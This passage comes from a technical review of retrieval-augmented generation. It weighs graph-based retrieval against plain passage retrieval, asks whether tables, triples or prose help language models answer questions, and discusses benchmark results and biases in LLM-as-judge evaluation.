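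When a system builds its graph in advance, extraction also depends on a guess about what people will ask. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* explains that indexing documents with the company's GraphRAG software requires a clear description of the intended user, because this shapes which entities and relations the model extracts. Later questions may not fit the guess. Su, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Clue-RAG*, give the example of a passage about a football match. A typical extraction keeps the triple recording Barcelona's first-leg win against Getafe, but drops the comparison of Lionel Messi's performance with Diego Maradona's "Goal of the Century". StructRAG doesn't have to predict the question, because it extracts information after receiving it.

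Finally, capable models can read prose, whereas earlier programs that couldn't interpret sentences needed text converted to tables. On the Loong benchmark, GPT-4.1 reading the original documents came within two points of a system that used a database extracted from them. This argument is less decisive than it looks, though, because models that are better at reading are also better at extracting data.

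### Graph as evidence or graph as index

The strict version of this view is that plain retrieval is enough and building a graph wastes money. The moderate version is that a graph is useful for finding passages, but the model should then answer from the passages. The graph is used like a book's index, to find the page that contains the answer.

If a user asks what links Alder to Cedar, a system that uses its graph as evidence gives the model triples such as (Mara Lind, left in 2022, Alder) and (Mara Lind, chair of, Cedar). A system that uses its graph as an index follows the same triples to notes 2 and 3 and gives the model the notes instead, so the model would still get the right date if extraction had recorded it wrongly.

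If the strict version of the argument is right, no graph will beat plain retrieval by a worthwhile margin. If the moderate version is right, a graph will help find scattered passages, but answers will get worse if the model isn't then given those passages.

### How community-based GraphRAG works

Microsoft's GraphRAG is the best-known system that uses a graph as evidence. Edge, Trinh and colleagues designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" (*From Local to Global*, 2024). No single chunk answers such a question, so plain retrieval returns whichever chunks resemble the question.

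GraphRAG first cuts the documents into chunks, 600 tokens long in the original experiments. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations in it, with a short description of each. From note 2 it might produce the entities Mara Lind, Birch and Alder, and a relation described as "Mara Lind left Alder in 2022". The system then merges entries with exactly the same name and summarises their descriptions. "Mara Lind" and "Lind" would stay separate, though Edge and colleagues say such duplicates do little harm because they usually end up in the same group. Relations that appear repeatedly get more weight in the graph.

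Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are sets of entities with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. It keeps dividing those communities until they can't be split further. A model then writes a report on each community. If a community's descriptions don't all fit in the prompt, reports on its sub-communities replace some of them. By this stage the text has been rewritten at least three times, as descriptions, merged descriptions and reports, and any of these rewrites could drop Alder's restated earnings.

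Global search answers questions using only the reports. It shuffles them and packs them into batches, and a model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards partial answers that score zero and puts the most helpful ones into a final prompt, which the model uses to write the full answer.

Local search is for questions about particular things. It finds the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, then gathers their neighbours, relations and community reports. It also collects chunks of the original text, according to the GraphRAG documentation page *local search*. It therefore mixes the two designs, using the graph as both index and evidence.

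Edge and colleagues tested global search on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news, with 125 generated questions for each. A language model compared the answers in pairs. It rated those from whole-collection methods more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in 72–83% of comparisons on the podcasts and 72–80% on the news, but rated plain retrieval's answers more direct.

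The experiment also included a control that ran the same batch-and-combine procedure over the original chunks, without a graph. The judge slightly preferred the graph reports, with win rates of 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news for the best-performing levels of report. But when Edge and colleagues counted the factual claims in each answer, they found no significant difference between the two methods. Both averaged about 31 to 34 claims, against 25 to 27 for plain retrieval. The improvement over plain retrieval seems to come from covering the whole collection, whatever form it is in.

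The graph did reduce the amount of text the model had to read for each question, to under 3% of the original. The top-level reports on the podcasts came to 26,657 tokens, compared with just over a million for the original text. Building the index took 281 minutes, which is worthwhile for someone with hundreds of broad questions but not for someone with two.

### A controlled comparison

Broad questions about themes aren't the kind this reference is mainly about. For lookup, comparison and path questions, the fullest test is the study by Han and colleagues, in the version they presented at the KDD conference in August 2026. They compared plain retrieval with four families of graph-based retrieval:

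- triples from a knowledge graph, either alone or with the text they came from;
- community-based GraphRAG, with local or global search;
- HippoRAG2, which uses a graph of entities to rank original chunks;
- RAPTOR, which searches a tree of summaries.

All the systems used the same chunk size, embedding model and default budget of ten retrieved items. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. Han and colleagues saved what each system retrieved and passed it through a single answering script, so that differences in prompts couldn't affect the scores. The answering models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These are the F1 scores with the 8B model on Natural Questions (lookup) and HotpotQA (path and comparison):

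| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.78 | 60.04 |
| Triples only | 34.28 | 25.02 |
| Triples with source text | 50.27 | 42.60 |
| Community-based, local search | 63.01 | 61.66 |
| Community-based, global search | 54.48 | 45.16 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.03 | 63.01 |
| RAPTOR | 60.04 | 61.31 |

Plain retrieval was the best method for lookup questions. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG2 beat it by 3 points, which is consistent with the moderate version of the case. Using triples alone lowered scores by 30 points on one dataset and 35 on the other, and adding the source text recovered about half of the loss.

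Han and colleagues traced much of the problem to gaps in the graph. Only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA appeared anywhere in it, and 65.5% for Natural Questions. They also checked how often the correct answer appeared in what each system retrieved. On HotpotQA, it was in the chunks from plain retrieval 88.6% of the time and in the retrieved triples 39.2% of the time. So out of 100 questions, roughly 34 had answers that extraction had left out, and another 27 had answers that were in the graph but that the search failed to return. Better extraction alone would fix only part of this. (The same check gives global search a much higher retrieval rate than local search, although local search answered far better. Those two rows may be swapped.)

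Han and colleagues scored each type of MultiHop-RAG question separately. "Inference" questions ask the model to identify something from clues in several articles, and "temporal" questions ask which event came first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, again with the 8B model.

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.16 | 57.59 | 30.70 | 96.01 | 67.02 |
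| Triples only | 55.76 | 22.55 | 18.70 | 98.67 | 41.24 |
| Triples with source text | 67.40 | 34.70 | 17.15 | 97.34 | 48.51 |
| Community-based, local search | 86.89 | 60.63 | 50.60 | 80.07 | 69.01 |
| Community-based, global search | 89.34 | 64.02 | 53.34 | 19.27 | 64.40 |
| HippoRAG2 | 91.54 | 58.41 | 49.91 | 85.71 | 70.27 |
| RAPTOR | 91.91 | 55.26 | 45.28 | 90.03 | 68.78 |

Global search scored highest on comparison and temporal questions. Without the unanswerable questions, it would also have come first overall, with about 70% against 63% for plain retrieval. But when the articles didn't contain an answer, the model using global search gave one anyway about four times out of five.

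These two results may be connected. Most comparison and temporal questions in this set have one-word answers such as "yes" or "no", so a model that always guesses will often be right, while one that replies that there isn't enough information scores nothing. Plain retrieval scored 30.70 on temporal questions, which is lower than random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions and suggests that the model often gave no answer. The triples-only system probably did the same, since its score was near-perfect on unanswerable questions and very low on the rest. Some of global search's lead on comparison questions could therefore come from answering more often.

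The amount of text matters too. Plain retrieval's ten chunks came to 3,631 tokens, while local search's ten entities, with their descriptions, relations and reports, came to 9,770. Han and colleagues reran plain retrieval with enough extra chunks to match, this time with the 70B model. Its overall score rose from 65.77 to 71.01, which cut the lead of local search (71.17) from 5.4 points to 0.2. Local search was still 5 points better on temporal questions, plain retrieval was 4 points better on inference questions, and they were less than a point apart on comparison questions. This is the study's best evidence for the strict version, because most of the graph's apparent benefit came from giving the model more text.

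On NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, none of the three structured methods beat plain retrieval overall. RAPTOR tied with it at 57.12%, HippoRAG2 scored 56.54% and local search 53.03%. Even on questions that required several steps, the four methods were within about a point of each other. HippoRAG2 beat plain retrieval on two later tests, by 40.3 to 35.1 on questions that span several long documents and by 0.525 to 0.511 on questions about long conversation histories. But it used 220.6 million tokens in the long-document test, almost seven times as many as plain retrieval.

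Han and colleagues then tried combining methods. With the 8B model on MultiHop-RAG, only local search answered 13.6% of the questions correctly, only plain retrieval answered 11.6%, and both answered about 55%. A system that always picked the right method would therefore score about 81%. In their "selection" strategy, a model classified each question as factual or reasoning-based, and sent factual ones to plain retrieval and the rest to local search. With the 70B model, this improved on the better single method by only 1.1%. "Integration", which put the results of both searches into the prompt, improved on it by 6.4%. Longer input probably explains some of that gain, given how much adding chunks helped plain retrieval. Still, the difference suggests that it is safer to keep the text alongside the graph than to predict which one to use for each question.

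*UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) compared Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG2, RAPTOR and plain retrieval on MuSiQue and three question sets that require less chaining of facts. The results depended heavily on the question set, but GraphRAG came last for factual correctness. The paper concludes in its subtitle that plain retrieval is "almost enough".

### Why earlier results looked better for graphs

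These results are hard to reconcile with the win rates of 70% and more in early work on GraphRAG. The discrepancy arises partly because the questions were different, and partly because the early win rates came from language models acting as judges, and factors unrelated to quality influence their verdicts.

Language models that judge answers are sensitive to the order in which they see them. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of meeting summaries, one based on local search, which uses a graph, and one on plain retrieval. GPT-4o judged the local-search summary more comprehensive 97% of the time when that summary came first and 12% of the time when it came second. The average is 54%, close to a tie, but a study that always put the graph-based summary first would have reported a large advantage for it.

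GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order and judged graphs less favourably. Averaged over both orders, it preferred local search for comprehensiveness 28% of the time on the meetings and 35% on a collection of stories, and global search only 3% and 8%. Global search kept a small advantage for diversity, at 57% and 54%, compared with 91% and 79% when GPT-4o was the judge. Most of these questions were about specific people or events, so the results show that a graph's reputation for thoroughness doesn't extend to narrower questions, but they don't refute Edge and colleagues on broad themes.

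Judging models also favor longer answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, which retrieves entities and relations and follows their links one step. In the usual single comparison, with the longer set placed first, that set won by 90% to 10%, and four other judging models made the same mistake. In a separate test that removed order effects, a 25-token difference between answers of about 200 tokens produced a gap of over 50 points in win rate. When a comparison of two different systems was run five times, each system won twice and one run was a tie.

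Earlier studies used flawed questions. They had a model write questions from a rough summary of the documents, and for the first Harry Potter novel this produced a question about how to predict box office success from datasets. Forty volunteers rated such questions 2.92 out of 5 for whether the book could answer them. Zeng and colleagues instead generated questions from the original passages together with particular entities, relations and groups of relations, and the volunteers rated these 4.40.

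The corrected procedure scores each pair of answers in both orders, rewrites the shorter answer to within about ten words of the longer one's length, allows ties and repeats the comparison 25 times. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat plain retrieval on 66.7% of questions. In the corrected test, it won on 39.06%. Ties account for some of that drop, but plain retrieval still beat LightRAG overall. Two other graph systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG and FastGraphRAG, did beat plain retrieval, though by less than 8 percentage points when averaged over three collections. These gains are small given how much more text the systems read. GraphRAG used 326,200 tokens per question and FastGraphRAG used 16,529, compared with 4,213 for plain retrieval.

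If anything, the questions in this test favoured graphs, since Zeng and colleagues generated them from a graph. Matching the answers' lengths may not have been neutral, because a system that gives a short, complete answer has to pad it, and a judge might reasonably mark the padding down.

### Answering from passages that a graph has found

Among systems that follow the moderate version, EffiRAG, described in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026), is one of the most explicit about using a graph as an index. A model reads each chunk once and extracts its entities and relations, linking each to the chunk that supports it. EffiRAG builds no communities or reports. When a question arrives, the system finds up to 16 similar entities, 16 similar relations and 8 similar chunks, then follows the links to add up to 4 more chunks. From these, it repeatedly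 picks the item that covers the most new names and noun phrases from the question per token, until it reaches 3,000 tokens. The model receives the chosen relations and chunks. Zhang and colleagues keep the chunks because a short relation may omit a date, a condition or a "not".

The test of EffiRAG used 120 generated questions about 20 documents in four subject areas. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a system won only if the model picked its answer both times. Costs cover building the index and answering all 120 questions.

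| Compared with EffiRAG ($0.408) | EffiRAG preferred | Other preferred | Split | Cost of other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG, graph and chunk search | 93 | 7 | 20 | $0.952 |
| PathRAG, which retrieves chains of relations | 39 | 26 | 55 | $0.954 |
| Plain retrieval | 58 | 15 | 47 | $0.139 |
| EffiRAG without a model for extraction | 44 | 26 | 50 | $0.226 |

EffiRAG beat LightRAG easily at less than half the cost. With larger collections and a filter that skips unpromising chunks, it stayed ahead at less than a quarter of the cost. But the result should be discounted somewhat. EffiRAG's score (the share of questions won, counting splits as half) was 0.86 over all the questions, but 0.68 where the two systems' answers differed in length by 20% or less. LightRAG is also a weak baseline, since it lost to plain retrieval in Zeng and colleagues' corrected test. And because LightRAG also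 passes source text to the model, the comparison doesn't cleanly test using a structure to find text against using the structure itself as evidence.

The comparison with plain retrieval is more informative. EffiRAG won 58 to 15, which counts against the strict version, at least for the broad questions in this test. But the length checks covered only the comparison with LightRAG, so length could explain some of this lead too. EffiRAG cost 27 cents more than plain retrieval, or about a fifth of a cent per question.

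To test whether the source chunks matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them from a related version of the system, leaving the model with only the extracted material. The judge preferred the version with chunks in 195 of 240 comparisons and the version without them in 44. But removing the chunks also cut the average context to 3,846 characters, when most other versions had over 30,000, so the result is less direct support for the moderate version of the case than it seems. Using 30,000 characters of triples in place of the chunks would have made a fairer comparison.

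Su and colleagues tested a similar design on path and comparison questions. Their index connects each chunk to its sentences and each sentence to the entities it mentions. The search moves between sentences and entities, and the model receives the chunks it reaches. In one variant, ordinary software splits the text into sentences and picks out the names, so building the index requires no language model. Averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and two answering models, F1 was 29.43 for plain retrieval, 42.56 for this variant and 45.76 when a language model rewrote every chunk into self-contained statements. The variant therefore achieved about 80% of the full gain. The search also uses a reranker, a separate model that rescores the results, and plain retrieval had none, so the gain can't all be attributed to the graph.

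The same experiment illustrates how much F1 penalises wordy answers. Local search from Microsoft's GraphRAG averaged 19.65 on F1, about 10 points below plain retrieval. When responses were scored only on whether they contained the correct answer, the two were nearly level at 36.47% and 37.84%.

Microsoft has also moved some way in this direction. *LazyGraphRAG*, from November 2024, describes a system that builds its graph from noun phrases that occur together and writes no reports in advance. When a question arrives, a model rates chunks of text for relevance, extracts the relevant claims and answers from those claims. Indexing costs 0.1% as much as for full GraphRAG. In judged comparisons on 5,590 news articles, the new system beat GraphRAG's global search at 4% of its cost per question. The system still extracts information, but it does so after receiving the question, so there is no need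 to guess in advance what will be relevant.

### What defenders of structure can reply

One reply is that Han and colleagues tested poor graphs. They built them with GPT-4o-mini, which was a cheap model even when the study began, and the absence of a third of the answers from a graph reflects the extractor more than graphs in general. When they rebuilt the graph for local search with GPT-4o, the 70B model's score on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.17 to 75.08, four points above plain retrieval with the larger text budget. Accuracy rose by 6 points on comparison questions and 9 on temporal questions, but fell by almost 8 on unanswerable ones, and the 8B model didn't improve overall. The reply is good for strong models, and current models should extract better than GPT-4o did.

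Evaluation can also be unfair to graphs. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) tested systems that trace links between a project's requirements. Only 12–23% of what GraphRAG retrieved was relevant, the worst result of any system. But the answering model ignored most of the irrelevant items, and 48–65% of the items it cited were relevant. GraphRAG was the best system or tied for best when judged by the citations in its answers. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also unreliable here. It changed 41% of its verdicts when only the embedding model was different, although different passages may have justified some of those changes.

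The evidence for graph-based retrieval is stronger on questions that cover a whole collection. In Zeng and colleagues' corrected test, all three graph systems still produced more comprehensive answers than plain retrieval on the largest collection, and their overall advantage generally grew with the size of the collection. Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* (June 2025) reports that LazyGraphRAG also beat plain retrieval that had room for a million tokens of text, so reading more may not always close the gap. *Beyond Vector Search* (2026), a test on climate science, found that combining chunk search, a knowledge graph and reranking retrieved more relevant material than chunk search alone, according to nearly all of its seven judging models. That test doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the reranking.

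Defenders can also point out that even a perfect index only finds the right passages, leaving the model to extract the figures from the prose and compare them. HippoRAG2, the best overall system in Han and colleagues' main test on MultiHop-RAG, scored less than a point higher than plain retrieval on comparison questions. StructRAG's tables had their clearest advantage in extracting and comparing the figures.

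## Whether structured form helps when no information is lost

StructRAG's low scores with any single structure may have arisen because models read those structures less well than prose, or because extraction lost facts before the answering model saw them. An experiment can separate these explanations by presenting the same facts in different forms.

Structures that a model extracts from a document can't show whether structured form itself helps, because the extraction may lose information. If a model turns note 1 into a table row and leaves out Alder's restated $3.8 million, a wrong answer doesn't show how well models read rows. To avoid this problem, some researchers start from an existing table or graph and write it out as prose, so that both versions hold the same facts. Other researchers use texts that people have marked up by hand, so that the structure is as complete as the annotators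 could make it. Both methods are imperfect, because prose made from a table is more regular than most human writing, and a marked-up document still contains sentences that the structure leaves out.

### The same records as prose, tables, JSON and triples

*Better Think with Tables* (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, on records of 100 soccer players, 100 films or 100 people, presented as tables or as prose. The prose about players and films was converted from tables. The records of people were originally prose, and any details missing from the matching table were removed.

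Each request had two conditions, such as being Argentinian and left-footed. The model had to list the matching players, delete them, edit their details, count them, add up their shirt numbers or pick the one with the highest number. There were 600 requests of each type.

The study's headline result is that tables improved performance by 40% in relative terms, or 5.3 points. Editing contributed the most to this gain. Its F1 rose from 8.5 to 20.5, and about half of that rise came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 21.9 to 70.4. F1 for listing rose from 55.5 to 62.1. Accuracy at picking the highest number, the request most like a comparison question, rose only from 24.8% to 26.0%.

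For the soccer records, the study also tried two forms between free prose and a table. In one, every sentence gave the attributes in the same order but in varied wording. In the other, every player got an identical sentence with different values filled in. These are averages over the eight models:

| Request | Free prose | Fixed order | Identical sentences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List (F1) | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
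| Delete (F1) | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| Edit (F1) | 12.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| Pick the highest (% correct) | 30.9 | 29.9 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Add up (% correct) | 13.9 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| Count (average error) | 8.05 | 7.40 | 6.92 | 6.28 |

Repetitive prose was slightly better than a table for picking the highest number and for adding numbers up. For listing, it gained 2.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the table. So some of the benefit comes from regular wording rather than from rows and columns.

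The study also tested triples and JSON, a data format that labels every value, as in {Name: Ronaldo, Number: 7}. With complete records, all the structured forms performed about equally well when GPT-4o listed players. But when the study deleted between 10% and 90% of the values at random, JSON and triples scored below ordinary prose at every level of deletion, while tables scored above it. A table has a blank cell where a value is missing, and the remaining values stay in their columns, whereas in JSON or a list of triples the entry disappears.

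Tables also used the fewest tokens in most cases. The complete soccer data, for example, has a name and five attributes for each of 100 players. By a rough count, triples need 1,500 labels and values for these 500 facts, because each fact repeats the player's name and the attribute's name. JSON needs 1,200, because it repeats the six labels for every player. A table needs 606, because the six headings appear only once.

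### Triples against documents, and prose against triples

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, took 800 Wikipedia documents and 523 biomedical abstracts that people had already annotated with triples. They used the triples to generate questions that take one, two or three steps to answer. Five models answered from either the document or its triples, listed in random order. The table gives GPT-4's exact-match scores.

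| Steps | Wikipedia, document | Wikipedia, triples | Biomedical, document | Biomedical, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.16 | 75.48 | 46.69 | 60.89 |
| 2 | 19.37 | 22.96 | 10.52 | 14.66 |
| 3 | 17.68 | 25.27 | 8.06 | 19.71 |

Triples gave better results in all 30 comparisons (five models, two collections and three path lengths). But the gain was largest on one-step questions, which only require looking up one fact. Averaged over the five models, it was about 20 points on Wikipedia and 10 on the biomedical abstracts, compared with 3 or 4 points on questions that required following several facts. GPT-4 still got most of these longer-path questions wrong when given every triple it needed.

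The documents were at a disadvantage here because they contained sentences unrelated to the question, whereas the triples included only relations that annotators had marked. The annotators had also worked out who pronouns referred to. A document might contain "she became Cedar's chair", where the triple would be (Mara Lind, chair of, Cedar). And because the questions came from the triples, the triples were bound to contain the answers in a convenient form.

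In a second experiment, without the unrelated sentences, Dai and colleagues turned Wikidata triples into prose using either fixed rules or a text-generating model called MVP. Accuracy generally fell as the text became more fluent, and was highest with triples in random order. MVP may have dropped or garbled some facts, but such errors are less likely to explain the lower accuracy on the rule-based prose.

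Wu, Qi and colleagues (2023) had found the opposite in *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer*. Their system retrieves up to five paths from a knowledge graph and rewrites them as prose before a model answers. One test used 14,872 two-step questions about films, and an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one of the right names. Every row in this table uses the same retrieved triples.

| Form of the facts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
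|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 96.98 | 96.78 | 93.19 |
| Prose from MTL, an off-the-shelf rewriter | 86.32 | 87.18 | 80.66 |
| Prose from MVP, another off-the-shelf rewriter | 96.13 | 98.04 | 92.91 |
| Prose from a specially trained rewriter | 97.77 | 99.07 | 97.63 |

The specially trained rewriter was a Llama 2 model, and its training explains much of its success. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT turn triples into prose, kept only the passages that led to correct answers, and trained the rewriter on those, so it learned a style that had already worked for question answering. MVP had no such training and did about as well as plain triples, while MTL did about 10 points worse. Converting a structure into text can also lose information. When Llama 2 13B answered from MTL's prose, it got 1,761 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from triples.

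### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies used ChatGPT. It gained 18 points from triples on the one-step Wikipedia questions and 4 points from the trained rewriter's prose on the film questions. But the studies used different kinds of prose. The Wikipedia experiment used encyclopedia articles, with their digressions and pronouns, while the film experiment used a few sentences that restated the relevant triples in a style selected for producing right answers.

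The amount of material probably matters too. MVP's prose did about as well as triples in the film experiment, where MVP had at most five short paths to rewrite. It did worse than triples in the Wikidata experiment, where some graphs included neighbouring facts up to two links away. A rewriter has more chances to drop something from a larger graph, and a paragraph about many entities is harder to search than a list.

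The film questions were also easy once the model had the right facts. The graph had only nine types of relation, and models scored above 93% with plain triples, so there was little room for improvement. On a second set, of Chinese questions mostly about robotics, ChatGPT scored 92.02 with triples and between 92.11 and 92.91 with prose.

The two results are therefore compatible. Short, relevant statements work well as triples or as sentences, and both are easier for a model to use than a document that contains the same facts among many others. The difference between triples and plain sentences seems small, and which works better may depend on who wrote the sentences.

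### Newer models

All the models in these comparisons are now old, and there are signs that form matters less to newer ones. *Better Think with Tables* includes a small test of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason at length before answering. On the soccer records in free prose, they scored 97.4 and 99.3 for listing players. Given a table, the best of the eight earlier models, GPT-4, scored 92.8. For adding up, the two newer models got 81.7% and 82.5% right from prose, while none of the earlier models got more than 55% in any form. Instructing the newer models to convert the text into a table internally before answering raised some scores and lowered others, and the average over the five percentage scores fell slightly for both. The test didn't give them an actual table, so one might still help, but they had almost no room to improve on listing.

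*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a larger test, run in July 2026 on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A program that used no language model generated 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, each with facts such as a founder or a date, so the models had to read the facts and couldn't recall them from training. Eliav presented the same facts as prose, plain lines, headed bullet points or tables, in contexts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

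Models answered nearly every question correctly in every format until the text reached somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy fell and differed between formats, by as much as 48 percentage points for one model at 128,000 tokens. No format was consistently the best, and one that ranked first for one model at one length ranked last for another. Accuracy depended instead on how close the text was to the most the model could handle. Near that limit, models failed mainly by refusing to answer.

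Eliav's questions each required only a single fact, so the result applies to lookup and not to comparison. Unlike in the soccer test, each invented entity had its own small table of attributes and values, so a reader couldn't compare dates by scanning one column. In this test, formatting also took 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text.

Two other recent studies compare different forms of the same content. *Semantic Triplet Restoration* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares two formats for tables with merged cells and several levels of headings. One is HTML, the markup behind web pages, and the other is triples that spell out the headings for each value, such as (2023.Q1, Revenue, 100). The triples matched or beat HTML on four question sets and used fewer tokens. Their relative benefit grew as the models got smaller, down to one with 0.6 billion parameters. Both formats are structured,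 so this isn't evidence for structure over prose. It suggests that weak models struggle to match values to their headings, and that stronger ones need less help.

*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) gave two models the same syllogisms (short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C") in words, in logical notation and as diagrams. The models were most accurate with notation, but the differences were modest. Diagrams did not consistently help the models, although studies have found that they help people.

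### Adding a structure while keeping the text

In all these experiments, the structure replaces the prose. A more cautious design adds a structure but keeps the text, so the model can still use anything the structure leaves out. *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a prompt that does this without a separate system. The prompt, called Structure of Thought, tells the model to list the key nodes in the text and the links between them, then answer from both the text and the structure. For the question about Alder and Cedar, the model would write down Mara Lind, the three companies and their connections, and could still check the notes before answering.

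Wang and colleagues compared this with answering directly and with ordinary step-by-step prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers but doesn't ask for a structure. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step | Structure of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.9 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 43.5 | 41.9 | 48.0 |
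| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 37.8 | 38.4 | 41.4 |
| ContractNLI (checking claims against contracts) | 55.8 | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| GovReport (summaries) | 32.0 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| QMSum (summaries) | 23.9 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| SummScreen (summaries) | 17.3 | 15.8 | 21.3 |

Structure of Thought improved every score, by an average of 5.7 points. The largest gain was 16.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and Wang and colleagues also report a gain of over 10% on MuSiQue. Both sets contain mostly path questions, where a list of links should be useful. However, step-by-step prompting without a structure produced 12.1 of the 16.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about three-quarters of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 5.4 points on that set and 4.9 on average.

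Across all eight tasks, step-by-step prompting did slightly worse than a direct answer, largely because of the summaries, which are a poor test of a prompt designed for reasoning. Structure of Thought beat step-by-step prompting by an average of 8.4 points on the summaries and 4.6 points on the other five tasks. A lead of 4.6 points is still worthwhile, especially since it takes only an extra sentence or two in the prompt.

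The same paper presents T2S-Bench, which tests how well models turn text into structures. It pairs diagrams from scientific papers with the passages that describe them, on the assumption that the diagrams are reliable because the researchers drew them and reviewers checked them. One part has 500 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about the structure, such as working out which components could have caused a failure. The 45 models tested answered 52.1% of these questions correctly on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81.4% correctly.

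The other part has 87 passages and tests how well models write structures. To limit the number of valid answers, it supplies half of the graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at finding the links when given the nodes, with an F1 of 86.9. When models had to name the nodes from the links, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 58.1%. Wang and colleagues call this second score node accuracy, but it measures the average similarity in meaning between the model's labels and the diagram's, so it doesn't show that the model missed 42% of the nodes. A reasonable label in different words could also lose marks, though the gap between the two scores is large enough to suggest that deciding what belongs in a graph is harder than linking the nodes.

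These scores make the gains from Structure of Thought more puzzling. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 35.8% for nodes and 44.4% for links, which suggests that its structures were often poor, yet the prompt raised its average on the eight tasks by about 5 points. Perhaps a rough structure is good enough when the model can still read the text. Or perhaps the model benefits from writing about the text before answering, and the form of its notes matters less.

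### Four possible causes of a gain

A structure can improve answers for at least four reasons, and most experiments change several of them at once.

A structure may help because it contains less irrelevant text than the original document. *SKA-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of irrelevant content without changing the form. It gave models the few triples needed for each question, then added increasing numbers of irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 67.53 with about 34 triples to 42.34 with about 1,170. Scores on tables also fell, from 27.56 to 13.05, as irrelevant rows were added. A structure full of unneeded facts can therefore be as distracting as a long document. Having less irrelevant text could explain much of the advantage of hand-annotated triples over Wikipedia documents, but little of the soccer result, where the prose and the table contained the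 same facts.

The structured form may also be shorter. Liu and colleagues increased irrelevant content and length together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Eliav's results suggest that length has little effect on lookup until the input nears the model's context limit, at least for 2026 models.

A third possibility is that structure helps by aligning comparable information, for instance by putting every company's earnings in one column. The soccer test supports this to some extent, since tables worked best when values were missing, but putting attributes in a fixed order within prose raised the listing score by only 1.2 points. Models may also be poor at using alignment. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) asked models 7,500 questions about the layout of 500 tables, then asked again after shuffling the rows or columns, a change that would hardly affect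 a person who reads by headings. The models' answers were often inconsistent, with a robustness score below 40%.

Finally, writing a structure produces extra reasoning tokens. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 300 tokens of nodes and links before answering does more computation than one that answers immediately. This can't explain gains from ready-made tables or triples, but it may explain much of the gain from Structure of Thought. The comparison with step-by-step prompting is only a partial control, because the two prompts may produce outputs of very different lengths.

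Researchers have measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next, but haven't settled whether structured form itself helps. Dai and colleagues found that Vicuna, an open chat model, gave answer words a larger share of its attention in triples than in prose. When a prompt contains only triples, this could be a side effect of length, since the shares add up to 100% and are split among fewer tokens. The difference persisted when both forms were in the same prompt, which is better evidence, but it doesn't show which feature of the triples was responsible.

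A single experiment could separate the four causes. It would take a set of company reports, with a person checking every relevant fact, and ask the same lookup, comparison and path questions about several versions. Each row of this table changes one thing:

| Possible cause | Compare this version | With this one |
|---|---|---|
| Less irrelevant text | The full reports | The relevant sentences, with meaningless filler to keep the length equal |
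| Shorter input | The relevant sentences with filler | The relevant sentences alone |
| Alignment | One sentence per fact, in random order | The same sentences, grouped by attribute with companies in a fixed order |
| Extra reasoning tokens | The text and a ready-made structure, with an immediate answer | The text alone, with the model writing that structure before it answers |

The last comparison needs one more control, in which the model writes ordinary prose notes with the same number of tokens as the nodes and links. If the notes help as much, the benefit comes from the writing and not from the structure. Adding a real table, padded to the length of the sentences, would also help show whether rows and columns add anything beyond a consistent order.

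The models should include current ones that reason before answering, because the results for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that such models can do much of the sorting themselves. If they score the same on every version, the reason to use a table would be other benefits, such as lower cost or the ability to run queries on it.

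## What extraction drops, distorts or splits apart

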